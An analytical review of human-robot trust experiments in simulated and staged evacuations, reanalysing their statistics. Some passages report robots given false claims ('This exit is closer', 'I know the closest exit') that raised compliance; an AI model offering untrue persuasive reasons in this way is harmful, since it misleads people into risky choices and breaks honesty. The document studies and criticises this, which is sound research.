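Phi is the product of the two counts in which the answers match minus the product of the two in which they don't, all divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (users, non-users, people who reported trust and people who did not). For the emergency study this gives (48 × 30 − 11 × 1) / √(59 × 31 × 49 × 41), or 0.745.

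Of the 49 people who reported trusting the robot, 48 used it, so the 74.5% figure is not the share of trusting participants who used it. The one exception had written that they trusted the robot *not* to find the exit. Nearly all the mismatches were people who used the robot without reporting trust, who made up 19% of users in the emergency study and 34% in the bonus study. Trust was therefore a very good predictor of use, and a better one than use was of trust.

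Among the 60 people in the emergency study whose guide had failed, whether they used the robot again depended closely on whether they said they still trusted it (phi is about 0.69). Mixing good guides, which nearly everyone used and trusted, with bad ones could therefore explain only part of the correlation.

### The prediction for a real corridor

Unlike participants in the mazes, people in real life rarely meet a guide robot in one fire and then choose whether to follow it in a second. They are more likely to see it make a mistake on an ordinary day. Robinette and colleagues simulated this in an online office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or with a needless detour through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked one about as far away.

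In the emergency, 71% of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had made the detour. (Other groups heard the robot apologise or make a promise.) The 24% figure is the strongest evidence for the team's claim that most people abandon a robot after one mistake, since only half had done so in the emergency mazes. This experiment is also a better test of overtrust than the mazes, because participants could see another way out. However, 36% of those led on the detour said the robot had guided them well, so not everyone regarded the detour as a failure.

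Robinette and colleagues knew that people might behave differently in a real emergency. Participants were probably safe at home, and the team acknowledged that pretending to be in an emergency was unlikely to produce the adrenaline of a real one. In related work, *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard found that people mostly understood a robot's signals about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person. But they noted that people might be more likely to obey a robot that was physically present.

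Still, the team's definition of risk implied that people in a real building would judge a robot that had just lost its way too risky to follow through smoke, because it seems more likely to guide them badly. Robinette later told the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that the team had expected people not to follow a robot that had proved untrustworthy on the way to the meeting room. If people in a real corridor behaved like those in the online office, only about one in four would follow the robot, and most of the others would head for a marked exit.

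## The 2016 experiment with smoke, a fire alarm and a faulty guide robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at Georgia Tech moved their office experiment from the screen into a real building. All 26 people in the two main groups followed the robot in the emergency instead of heading for the marked exit, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller follow-up conditions, in which the robot failed more obviously and a few people refused to follow it.

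### How the researchers staged the fire

The 42 volunteers were mostly college students. Each received $10, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and none knew there would be an emergency. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the cover story was that participants would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so participants knew that the robot itself was under study.

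In the WUSF interview *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette described the robot as a red base on four wheels with a lighted sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding LED-lit wands. The team chose arms after earlier design tests in which people could not work out directions from a robot's movement alone. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

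Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a main experiment with 26 people. For half of them, the robot drove straight to the conference room. For the other half, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Participants then sat behind a closed door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

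Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing with its arms. It directed them to a back door that they had never used and that had no exit sign. They had come in through the front door, which was marked with an exit sign.

All 26 participants followed the robot's directions. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them.

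The total of 42 appears to leave out four people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people began the main experiment, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed two more. The 26 who followed the robot and the 16 in the later conditions already add up to 42.

### What 13 out of 13 can show

The 13 people who had seen the robot go wrong are the most important group for assessing overtrust. All of them followed it, but the group is too small to show that everyone would.

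If each person who has seen the robot err follows it anyway with probability *p*, the chance that all 13 out of 13 follow is *p*¹³. An exact 95% confidence interval includes every value of *p* for which that chance is at least 2.5%. Solving *p*¹³ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.753, so the interval runs from about 75% to 100%. The table gives *p*¹³ for several values of *p*.

| Share who would follow after the fault | Chance that 13 out of 13 follow |
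|---|---|
| 24%, as in the online office | About 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 80% | About 5% |
| 90% | About 25% |

The result therefore rules out the team's prediction. A detour led three quarters of the online participants to abandon a robot, but it did not have the same effect in the building. It could still have had a moderate effect. If the wrong turn had made one person in ten stop following the robot, a group of this size would still have shown no effect a quarter of the time.

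The comparison between the two groups is also inconclusive. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the estimated effect of the fault is zero, but a standard interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) extends about 23 percentage points in each direction.

All 13 people in the direct group followed the well-behaved robot, compared with 71% online. If the true rate in the building had also been 71%, the chance of all 13 following would have been about 1 in 86. Something about the real setting seems to have raised compliance whether or not the robot had made a mistake. Such high compliance makes the comparison harder to interpret, as it did in Salem's experiment, where nearly everyone threw away the letters.

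The two people who stayed in the conference room add a little more uncertainty. The sources do not give their group. If both had seen the faulty robot, 13 of 15 people in that group would have followed it, with an interval of about 60% to 98%. There is a good reason to leave them out, since they never came out into the corridor and did not have to choose between the exits. But an evacuation robot would have failed to get them out, and such robots are meant partly to help people who ignore alarms.

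It is also unclear how many of the 13 thought the robot had made a mistake, since many people in the online office had not minded the detour. Entering a wrong room and circling in it is a more obvious error, but a visitor who does not know the building might still take it for part of the route or the test.

### A broken robot, an immobile robot and a dark room

After everyone had followed the robot, the team tested three more conditions to find out what would deter people from doing so. Wagner's slides give the size of two of these groups, and subtraction gives the third.

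| Condition | What went wrong | People | Went where the robot directed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 13 | 13 |
| Circuitous | Wrong room and two circles on the way to the conference room | 13 | 13 |
| Broken | The robot stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | 9 of 10 in these two conditions together |
| Immobilized | The robot failed and stayed in place | 5 | (see above) |
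| Incorrect guidance | The robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the alarm | 6 | 2 |

The figure of 9 out of 10 comes from combining two accounts. Robinette told WUSF that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three went to the front door. According to Gizmodo, two people in the dark-room condition squeezed into the room past a couch that partly blocked the doorway, two stood with the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the exit they knew. Subtracting those six and the 26 from the main experiment leaves ten people, of whom nine followed the robot and one went to the front door.

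Participants in the broken condition almost certainly noticed the fault, because an experimenter apologised, said that the robot had broken down again, and told them how to walk to the conference room. This condition is therefore better evidence than the circuitous one that people will follow a robot they know has failed, although its group was much smaller. But participants who later saw the same robot lit up and moving its arms may have assumed that somebody had fixed it.

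That assumption would be harder to make about a robot that failed and stayed put, because people could follow it only by going where it pointed. Engadget mentions that people followed the robot even when it appeared to break down during the fire, which may refer to this condition.

Nine of the ten people in the two conditions followed the robot, with a wide exact confidence interval of about 56% to nearly 100%. Adding the 13 people from the circuitous group gives 22 of 23 who followed after some earlier failure, with an interval of about 78% to nearly 100%. Pooling the groups somewhat strengthens the case against a large effect of earlier failure, but it treats three different failures as the same.

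The dark room was different because the robot's directions looked wrong when people had to act on them. The published abstract gives no counts for the dark room, but it states that most people did not choose to leave safely the way they had come in. This fits the press account, in which four of the six did not. Only two of those four went into the room, so the abstract's wording does not mean that most people obeyed the robot. The other two waited beside the robot instead of going where it pointed, though in a real fire waiting in a smoky corridor could have been just as dangerous.

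Even with six people, the drop in compliance is hard to attribute to chance. Across the main experiment and the dark-room condition, four people did not go where the robot directed them, and all four were among the six it directed to the dark room. If the condition had made no difference, that would happen about once in 2,400 times. Both people who left by the known exit were also in this group, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The team added the condition later and did not assign people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain the difference in compliance.

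The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. This conclusion fits the figures but rests on very few people, and only two of the six went to the front door. The condition also changed two things at once, because the robot gave bad directions and the place it pointed to was visibly dark and hard to enter. People may have lost confidence in the robot, or they may have had no opinion of it and been unwilling to climb past a couch into the dark.

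All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, but five of the 42 volunteers overall did not. Robinette's widely repeated statement in Georgia Tech's announcement, that all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions however well it had performed before, is therefore too strong.

### The reasons people gave

Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they felt nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. Some cited the sign on its side as a reason, according to Engadget. The sign may have worked like the cookie box and company branding at the Harvard dormitories.

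It was not unreasonable for participants to believe that the robot knew more than they did. A building's owner could connect an emergency robot to the smoke detectors, and the participants did not know where the fire was. Pointing towards a fixed exit is also easier than driving through an office to a particular room, so someone could think that the robot was poor at escorting visitors and still expect it to know the way out. The researchers found it worrying that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after it has made mistakes in a related task. They suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency.

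According to Wagner, participants concentrated on the robot, which may be why few of them noticed the exit sign. But they already knew about the front door, because they had recently walked in through it. They could have left the same way, as three of the 42 did.

The circuitous robot may have made it harder for participants to remember the way out, because those who followed it into a wrong room and out again had a more complicated route to remember than those it led directly. The fault was supposed to make people trust the robot less, but it could also have made them less sure of finding their own way out, and the two effects would partly cancel. Asking participants to point towards the entrance before the alarm went off would have shown whether this happened.

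Gizmodo reports that all six people in the dark-room condition later said they would not trust the robot again. During the alarm, two of them had gone into the room, two had waited in the corridor, and only two had walked away from the robot. A questionnaire after the event would have made all six look equally wary, despite these differences in behaviour.

### Students, smoke and an unmarked door

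The researchers themselves raised doubts about the result. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they suggested that participants may have known they were in no real danger, that young university students may trust technology more than other people do, and that some may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment.

The last possibility is especially hard to dismiss. The researchers had asked participants to follow the robot and had said they were testing its guidance. When the alarm sounded, nobody had told the participants that the task was over. A participant unsure whether the smoke was part of the study could sensibly keep following the only instruction they had received. They would then behave the same way whether the robot had driven well or badly on the way in.

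Robinette told WUSF that the three people who went to the front door found an experimenter there and asked what was going on. Participants who knew that a researcher was in the building also had reason to think somebody would step in if anything went seriously wrong. But the person best able to explain the alarm was at the known exit, which should have drawn people to the front door, and very few went there.

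Another difficulty is that smoke filled the corridor through which participants had entered, so going back meant walking into it, and they could not tell where the fire was supposed to be. Gizmodo suggests that people may have thought the robot was sending them to the better exit, for instance because the fire was near the entrance. In that case, the front door was not clearly safer, and following the robot was a reasonable risk.

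A later experiment avoids some of these objections. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) describe one condition of a larger study in which a robot led people to a room in an office building and the researchers triggered smoke alarms four minutes after they sat down. They mention no artificial smoke. Both exits had clear exit signs. The robot led people towards the more distant and less familiar one, and 12 of the 14 participants followed it. The participants were aged 20 to 65, with an average age of 28.5.

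*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) appears to cover the whole of the same study, which included individuals, groups and two kinds of robot guidance. The study had 112 participants, and the paper reports that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106, so it probably excludes six participants.

These results make it unlikely that the 2016 finding depended on having very few participants, on smoke in the familiar corridor or on the lack of a sign over the back door. They answer the objection about students less well, because the researchers recruited partly through university announcements, although the age range was wider. They also do not show that people disregard faults, because Nayyar and colleagues describe no staged mistake on the way to the room that would have given participants a particular reason to doubt the robot. As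 in 2016, participants knew that they had signed up for a study involving a robot.

### Whether people believed in the fire

The smoke was meant to make the emergency convincing, but it only partly worked. Wagner reports that participants gave it low scores for realism, though their answers on a confusion scale changed noticeably. They seem to have been more unsure of what was happening than afraid of being burned.

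Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains why convincing emergency experiments are hard to run. Fear changes how people make decisions, but only if they believe they may be in danger. If a staged emergency frightens people, someone could panic and get hurt, but if it fails to convince them, the data are of uncertain value. At a university, word that the emergency is staged can also spread so fast that researchers may have to finish within a few days and nights. Wagner argues that simulations need support from physical experiments, and says that his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations this way had produced mixed results.

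Any participant who thought the smoke was staged was choosing between two doors that both seemed safe, so their choice is weak evidence about trust.

Real alarms don't always frighten people either, and Georgia Tech notes that people often stay in a building when the alarm sounds. A mildly puzzled participant in a smoky corridor may therefore resemble many people in the first minutes of a real fire, before they know how serious it is. The experiment is probably more informative about those minutes than about what people do once they can see flames.

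### What a group without a robot would have shown

The 2016 experiment had no group that faced the smoke without a robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) still listed a comparison with unguided people only as a possible addition to its new virtual-reality experiments.

The experiment did not measure where participants would have gone without the robot, but research on real evacuations gives some indication. As Wagner points out, people tend to leave by the door they came in by, and may pass a nearer emergency exit to do so. If the 26 participants had behaved like most evacuees, they would have gone to the front, so the robot very likely changed where they went.

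The experiment cannot show how much of this influence came from the guide being a robot. A lit arrow on a stand or a person in a reflective vest might have sent just as many people to the back door. If so, the result would reflect how people respond to any official-looking direction in a confusing situation, and would be little evidence about robots in particular. A comparison group guided by an arrow would have helped to separate these explanations. To test the effect of a witnessed fault, some people in that group would also have needed to see an arrow give a wrong direction on the way in.

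### Which conditions show overtrust

The 13 people with the direct robot complied with its guidance. They had seen it do its job once and had no evidence that it was unreliable, so their behaviour could reflect well-founded trust, overtrust or mere willingness to go along with the study.

The 13 participants with the circuitous robot show that people can still follow a robot soon after it makes a mistake. This is a stronger finding, and the one that contradicts the online experiments. It does not demonstrate overtrust, because some participants may not have recognised the mistake, the front door was not clearly safer, and the robot did direct them to a real exit. The experiment also does not measure the robot's reliability, because a hidden person decided when it would be right.

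But those 13 people, like the other 13, could not check that the back door led outside. If it had opened onto a locked stairwell, they would have seen the same corridor and the same lit robot pointing the same way, and presumably most of them would still have gone to that door. The main experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how people respond to a robot whose error they cannot see, provided they would behave similarly in a real fire.

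The robot's earlier failure was more obvious in the broken and immobilized conditions, so the nine people who followed it in those conditions are more likely to have overtrusted it. Whether they did depends on the same unanswered question about the front door.

The dark room was the only condition in which participants could see both the robot's error and a clearly better way out. The two people who pushed past the couch are the experiment's best evidence of overtrust. The two who stood beside the robot may also have overtrusted it, if they were waiting for it to do something useful, but they may equally have been waiting for a researcher. The experiment therefore found two to four possible cases of overtrust among 42 people, and these count only if the people involved thought the smoke might be real.

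## Crowds, apologies and stated reasons in evacuations, 2015 to 2020

The same researchers, and later colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, used on-screen experiments to test what happens when a robot apologises for its mistakes and when people run past it towards another exit. Neither happened in the smoke-filled corridor. Many people online abandon a robot that has led them astray, so these experiments can measure what makes people follow it again and what makes more of them abandon it.

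### Apologies and promises after a detour

In the 2015 online office experiment, a detour by the robot cut the share of people following it from 71% to 24%. In six further groups, the robot also made the detour, and a speech bubble appeared above it, either on arrival at the meeting room or after the fire alarm. Most of the bubbles were attempts at trust repair, meaning words or actions intended to restore trust after a failure.

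Robinette and colleagues took the idea of robot apologies and promises from research on people. In one investment game, players forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, but an apology without a promise had no effect. The researchers first tried messages straight after the detour, but these did not help significantly. They then had the robot claim, during the emergency, that its exit was closer. When that worked, they moved the apology and the promise to the emergency too. They expected the new timing to make no difference, because participants had understood and remembered the earlier messages.

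| Message | When it appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None, after the direct route | | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| None, after the detour | | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Empty speech bubble | Emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | After the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | After the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | Emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
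| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | Emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| "This exit is closer." | Emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

These counts are worked out from the group sizes, p-values and total number of followers that the team published. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect.) *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) gives the result as 40% for early apologies and promises and 79% for late ones, but those figures fit only the promises. Delaying the apology had a smaller effect than delaying the promise, and that effect was not significant (p = 0.089).

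The wording of the promise changed along with its timing, from "next time" to "this time". Robinette and colleagues suggest that people discount a promise about "next time" because next time may never come, whereas "this time" refers to a decision they are about to make. If so, the wording may have mattered as much as the timing.

The team included an empty speech bubble to test whether a bubble simply draws attention to the robot. It did not raise following significantly above 24%, so the team concluded that the content of the messages mattered. But participants followed the robot about as often with the empty bubble as with the early apology or the early promise. The late promise and the claim about the exit still did clearly better than the empty bubble, while the late apology's advantage over it could more easily be chance (p ≈ 0.06).

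The most troubling of the successful messages is "This exit is closer." The robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, so the message was not really true, and participants did not try to check it. After giving it, a robot that had just lost its way had as many followers as one that had made no mistake, although it was no more reliable than before.

### Why a late message worked better

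Nayyar and Wagner repeated the comparison and varied the conditions to find out why timing mattered. They shortened the survey between the detour and the alarm and limited how long the late message stayed on screen. They also asked two groups to leave the building with no emergency and no visible countdown.

| Condition | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 70% |
| Shorter survey before the alarm | 33% | 58% |
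| Late message shown for 5 seconds | | 68% |
| Late message shown for 3 seconds | | 53% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The basic version reproduced the timing effect. One possible explanation is that participants may forget an early apology before the alarm, and may have forgotten the mistake by the time of a late apology. With the shorter survey, both figures changed in the direction this explanation predicts, but neither change was significant.

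Nayyar and Wagner also concluded that a message works only if people have time to read and absorb it, because fewer people followed the robot when the message lasted three seconds. But they compared the brief messages with the early one, not with the untimed late one. The drop from 70% to 53% is based on only 63 people and could easily be chance.

Their third explanation is that people attend to fewer cues in an emergency, so a message from the robot at that moment influences them more. This fits the finding that timing made little difference when there was no emergency. Wagner and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the corridor study. They report that most participants in that study recognised the robot's earlier mistake and followed it anyway.

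Both experiments probably exaggerate the timing effect because the researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. This removed 29% of the otherwise valid participants in the first experiment and 234 of 558 people in the second. Participants given an early message all saw it before choosing an exit. But in the basic version of the second experiment, a late message was visible only while the robot was in view, so people who turned away at once had less time to read it and were more likely to be excluded.

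Nayyar and Wagner recruited 60 people for each condition but kept only 33 in the basic late group, of whom 23 (70%) followed the robot. Even on the extreme assumption that none of the missing 27 would have followed it, the rate would have been 38%, still higher than the 23% for the early message. The timing effect is probably real but smaller than the reported difference.

### An apology with a sad face

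In a later experiment with a physical robot, an immediate apology appeared to do more to repair trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot with a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted stored bricks in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

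Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100. In the fetching task, the average fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%. The robot's ratings for warmth and communication recovered more than its ratings for competence, so the apology seems to have restored people's liking for the robot more than their confidence that it would do the job. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to give it another chance, compared with 63% after two.

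Every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without it. It also measured self-reported trust, whereas the office experiments measured whether people followed the robot while a countdown ran. People may well feel better about a robot after an apology and still not rely on it. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology.

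### When a crowd runs the other way

People escaping a building usually have other people to follow. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) recruited 480 people online, 60 for each of eight conditions, and gave them 40 seconds to get out of a virtual office. In half of the conditions, animated figures ran to the left as soon as the emergency began, while the robot directed the participant to the right. The two exits were out of sight and equally far away.

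The researchers also varied how the robot gave guidance and whether it had made an earlier mistake, a figure-of-eight detour on the way to the meeting room. In the shepherding method, one robot led the way and stopped or moved closer if the participant did not follow. In the handoff method, three stationary robots along the route pointed the way, with the first pointing towards the second.

| Guidance | Crowd | Followed after no mistake | Followed after the detour |
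|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherding | No | 75% | 60% |
| Shepherding | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Handoff | No | 27% | 19% |
| Handoff | Yes | 2% | 3% |

When the shepherding robot had made the detour and the crowd ran the other way, 78% of participants followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. The detour reduced the share who followed the shepherding robot by 33 percentage points when there was a crowd and by 15 when there was not, though the 15-point drop could be due to chance (p is about 0.08).

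A likely reason is that the crowd gave people who doubted the robot somewhere else to go. Having an alternative would also explain why only 24% followed the robot after a detour in the 2015 office, compared with 60% here when there was no crowd. In the office, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot took the nearby marked exit. The two simulations also differed in other ways, including the time limit and how persistent the robot was when people held back.

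Both exits in this simulation were equally good, so following the crowd was not a mistake. A running crowd is also some evidence of where to go, because the people in it may know something others don't. In a real building, however, crowds tend to head for the same exit and can cause deadly congestion there. One purpose of an evacuation robot would be to send some people to other exits. Judging by these figures, a robot would have trouble doing that if people had recently seen it make a mistake.

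The handoff method did badly in the simulation even with no mistake and no crowd, but that result may not hold in real buildings. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* covered two approaches to robot guidance, and its overall following rate was about 95%, so it is unlikely that either approach failed so badly. The crowd's effect may also differ outside the simulation, since animated strangers on a screen may be more or less persuasive than colleagues in a corridor.

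### Four reasons to follow a robot

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether giving a reason could persuade people to follow the robot instead of the crowd. They reused the shepherding robot, the detour and the running figures, and recruited 240 people, 60 for each of four messages. All four messages began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason.

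One of the reasons, "because I am a robot", was a placebic explanation, which is phrased as a reason but gives no relevant information. The no-message group in the table is the 12% group from the earlier crowd experiment.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Request to follow, with no reason | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
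| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

The percentages rise steadily, but only three of the differences were significant. The "emergency robot" message (p = 0.013) and the "closest exit" message (p = 0.00035) both did better than no message, and "closest exit" did better than the plain request (p = 0.018). Five groups allow ten comparisons, and after a strict correction for that many, only the difference between "closest exit" and no message would remain significant. That comparison relies on a group recruited for a different experiment, although the simulation and procedure were nearly the same.

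The placebic explanation did not do significantly better than either no message or the plain request. The comparison with the plain request, 15 followers against 13, is the real test of an empty reason because the two messages are otherwise identical. Groups of this size could miss an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points, so the experiment does not show that empty reasons are useless either. The abstract's claim that explanations increase following even when they are uninformative goes beyond this evidence. The paper's conclusion is more careful and leaves the question to future work.

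The most effective reason was again untrue, or at least unfounded, because the two exits were the same distance away. But it was relevant to the decision, and participants in a hurry could not easily check it. Specific, plausible and false reasons may therefore be more dangerous than empty ones when a robot is mistaken. This matters for robots that use a language model to write their explanations.

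Participants' accounts again differed from their behaviour. Across the four message groups, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% followed it, according to their recorded movements.

### A longer explanation

Nayyar and colleagues then recruited another 120 people to compare the "closest exit" message with a much longer one. In the long version, the robot said that there was an emergency in another part of the building and that it knew where. It also said that it had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one.

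The extra detail did not persuade more participants to follow the robot. With the long message 39% followed it, and with the short one 42% did, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.678). The same short reason had produced a similar rate, 44%, in the first experiment.

People who received the long message took 7.47 seconds longer to get out, nearly a fifth of the 40 seconds allowed in the crowd experiment. The paper reports this delay as significant, with t(29) = 2.04 and p = 0.004, but that t value gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline. An ordinary two-group comparison with 29 degrees of freedom would also involve only 31 people, while the analysis included 116. Reading a paragraph during an evacuation plausibly takes several seconds, but this experiment provides only modest evidence of how many.

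### The photocopier study behind placebic explanations

The wording of the robot's messages comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier just before they paid and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

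| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues argued that people respond to small requests by following a familiar script, in which they agree to a favour if given a reason, without considering its content. When the favour takes more effort, they start to think about the reason, and an empty one is no longer enough to persuade them.

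Later writers often leave out that second half. The robot paper summarises the study as showing that giving an explanation was enough to make people comply. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, finds the same simplification in a business book and an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The original evidence is also weak. For small and big favours combined, compliance was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with a placebic reason and 62.5% with a real one. According to the critique, the 12.5-point advantage of a placebic reason over no reason has a standard error of about 11 points. For small favours alone, the advantage is 33 points, just over two standard errors, but it is based on only 30 people. The claim that placebic reasons work for small favours but not big ones depends on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19,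 which could be chance.

Attempts to repeat the result have not strengthened it. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), the psychologist Valerie Folkes reported four studies that used the same method. People at the copier were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two of her other studies included requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its result. Folkes changed some of the conditions, so hers was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one most people remember.

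Even taken at face value, the copier study gives little reason to expect a placebic explanation to work in a fire. The empty reason made no difference when the favour was big, and following a robot that has just got lost, against a crowd, is more like a big favour than a small one. Nayyar and colleagues nevertheless predict that placebic explanations would have more influence in a real evacuation, when people are under duress. That could happen if fear leaves people less able to think about what they hear, but Langer's theory implies the opposite, because it holds that people pay more attention when a response demands more of them. The simulation cannot show which prediction is right, because its participants were under a time limit but in no danger.

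## Simulated fires, shootings and drone strikes, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University moved their evacuation experiments into virtual reality (VR), where a robot could lead people towards a fire or a gunman without putting them in danger. The researchers could also add a group that faced the same emergency without a robot's guidance, which the 2016 corridor experiment lacked. In the main study, reported in December 2026, 59% of participants followed a robot towards the danger after it had lost its way twice. When the robot shut down instead, everyone fled or hid.

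### How the virtual building works

Wagner and colleagues used VR because staging emergencies in real buildings is difficult and dangerous, and because they wanted to vary more than a real corridor allows, such as the cause of the emergency and the robot's body. The system records which door participants choose, where they look, how close they stay to the robot and how hard they grip the controllers, so researchers can check whether someone who walked past an exit sign had looked at it.

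Holbrook, Holman and colleagues described the procedure in 2023, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*:

1. A physical robot in the laboratory tells the participant that the study is about possible new campus buildings. It says that it will come along into the simulation, but that a separate program will choose the buildings and events at random.
2. The participant sits in a swivel chair, wearing a headset and shoe attachments that turn sliding feet into walking. The headset shows a copy of the same laboratory, with the robot standing where it really stands. A virtual lift, in a part of the room that the participant has never seen, leads to the other buildings.
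3. In the first building, the robot gives a tour and then encourages the participant to explore freely for two minutes. It later asks the participant to lead the way out through any exit they like.
4. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors and acknowledges its confusion. The participant then rates it on a virtual tablet, including how likable and intelligent it seems.
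5. A few seconds later, the emergency begins.

In the shooting scenario, the participant hears gunshots and screams, sees a simulated bystander die, and has a nearby window shatter over them. The robot asks the participant to follow it, has them hide instead of using the nearby exits, and then heads for a distant exit close to the gunman, although other people have just escaped through the nearer ones. In the fire scenario that Wagner and colleagues describe, smoke fills the building and bystanders collapse as the robot leads the participant through the corridors.

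The free exploration answers an objection to the 2016 study, in which nobody had told participants that they could stop following the robot. In this study, they had already explored on their own and chosen an exit. But the robot also did much of an experimenter's job by explaining the task, telling participants where to go, and directing them to the surveys. Even after two minutes of exploring freely, participants might reasonably have thought that ignoring the robot meant disobeying the study's instructions. The consent procedure had also warned them that a life-threatening emergency was possible, so they may have been less surprised than people in a real building would be.

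Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by whether participants followed the robot's advice, but some of that advice was not clearly bad. Hiding from a gunman can be sensible, and they call a large whiteboard in the room an ideal place to hide. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an undated profile of Holbrook's laboratory, says that more than half of the participants in one study delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. If the emergency was a shooting, this delay is weaker evidence of overtrust than walking towards gunfire.

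### The fire and shooting study of December 2026

홍 (2026) gives the fullest account of the completed study in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, a report for the South Korean news site Insight. Its headline says that three in five people ignored the exit and headed into the flames. The UC Merced team tested about 300 students and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior*. *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, in the Turlock Journal, also reports that nearly three in five followed the robot.

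According to 홍, the team reproduced its laboratory down to a red stapler on the desk. During the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device worn around the neck and felt warm air from a heater. During the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass that the team had recorded. The robot had already gone the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. When it announced an emergency and asked people to follow, most walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

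홍 gives percentages but no group sizes. The overall figure of 59% is exactly halfway between the figures for the two robots, so their groups were probably about equal in size. The intervals below assume that each of the three conditions in the 2023 design had 100 of the 300 people.

| Condition | Went towards the danger | 95% interval if each group had 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 69% | 59% to 77% |
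| Less human-like robot | 49% | 39% to 59% |
| Both robots together | 59% | 52% to 66% |
| Robot shut down | 0% (all fled or hid) | 0% to 4% |

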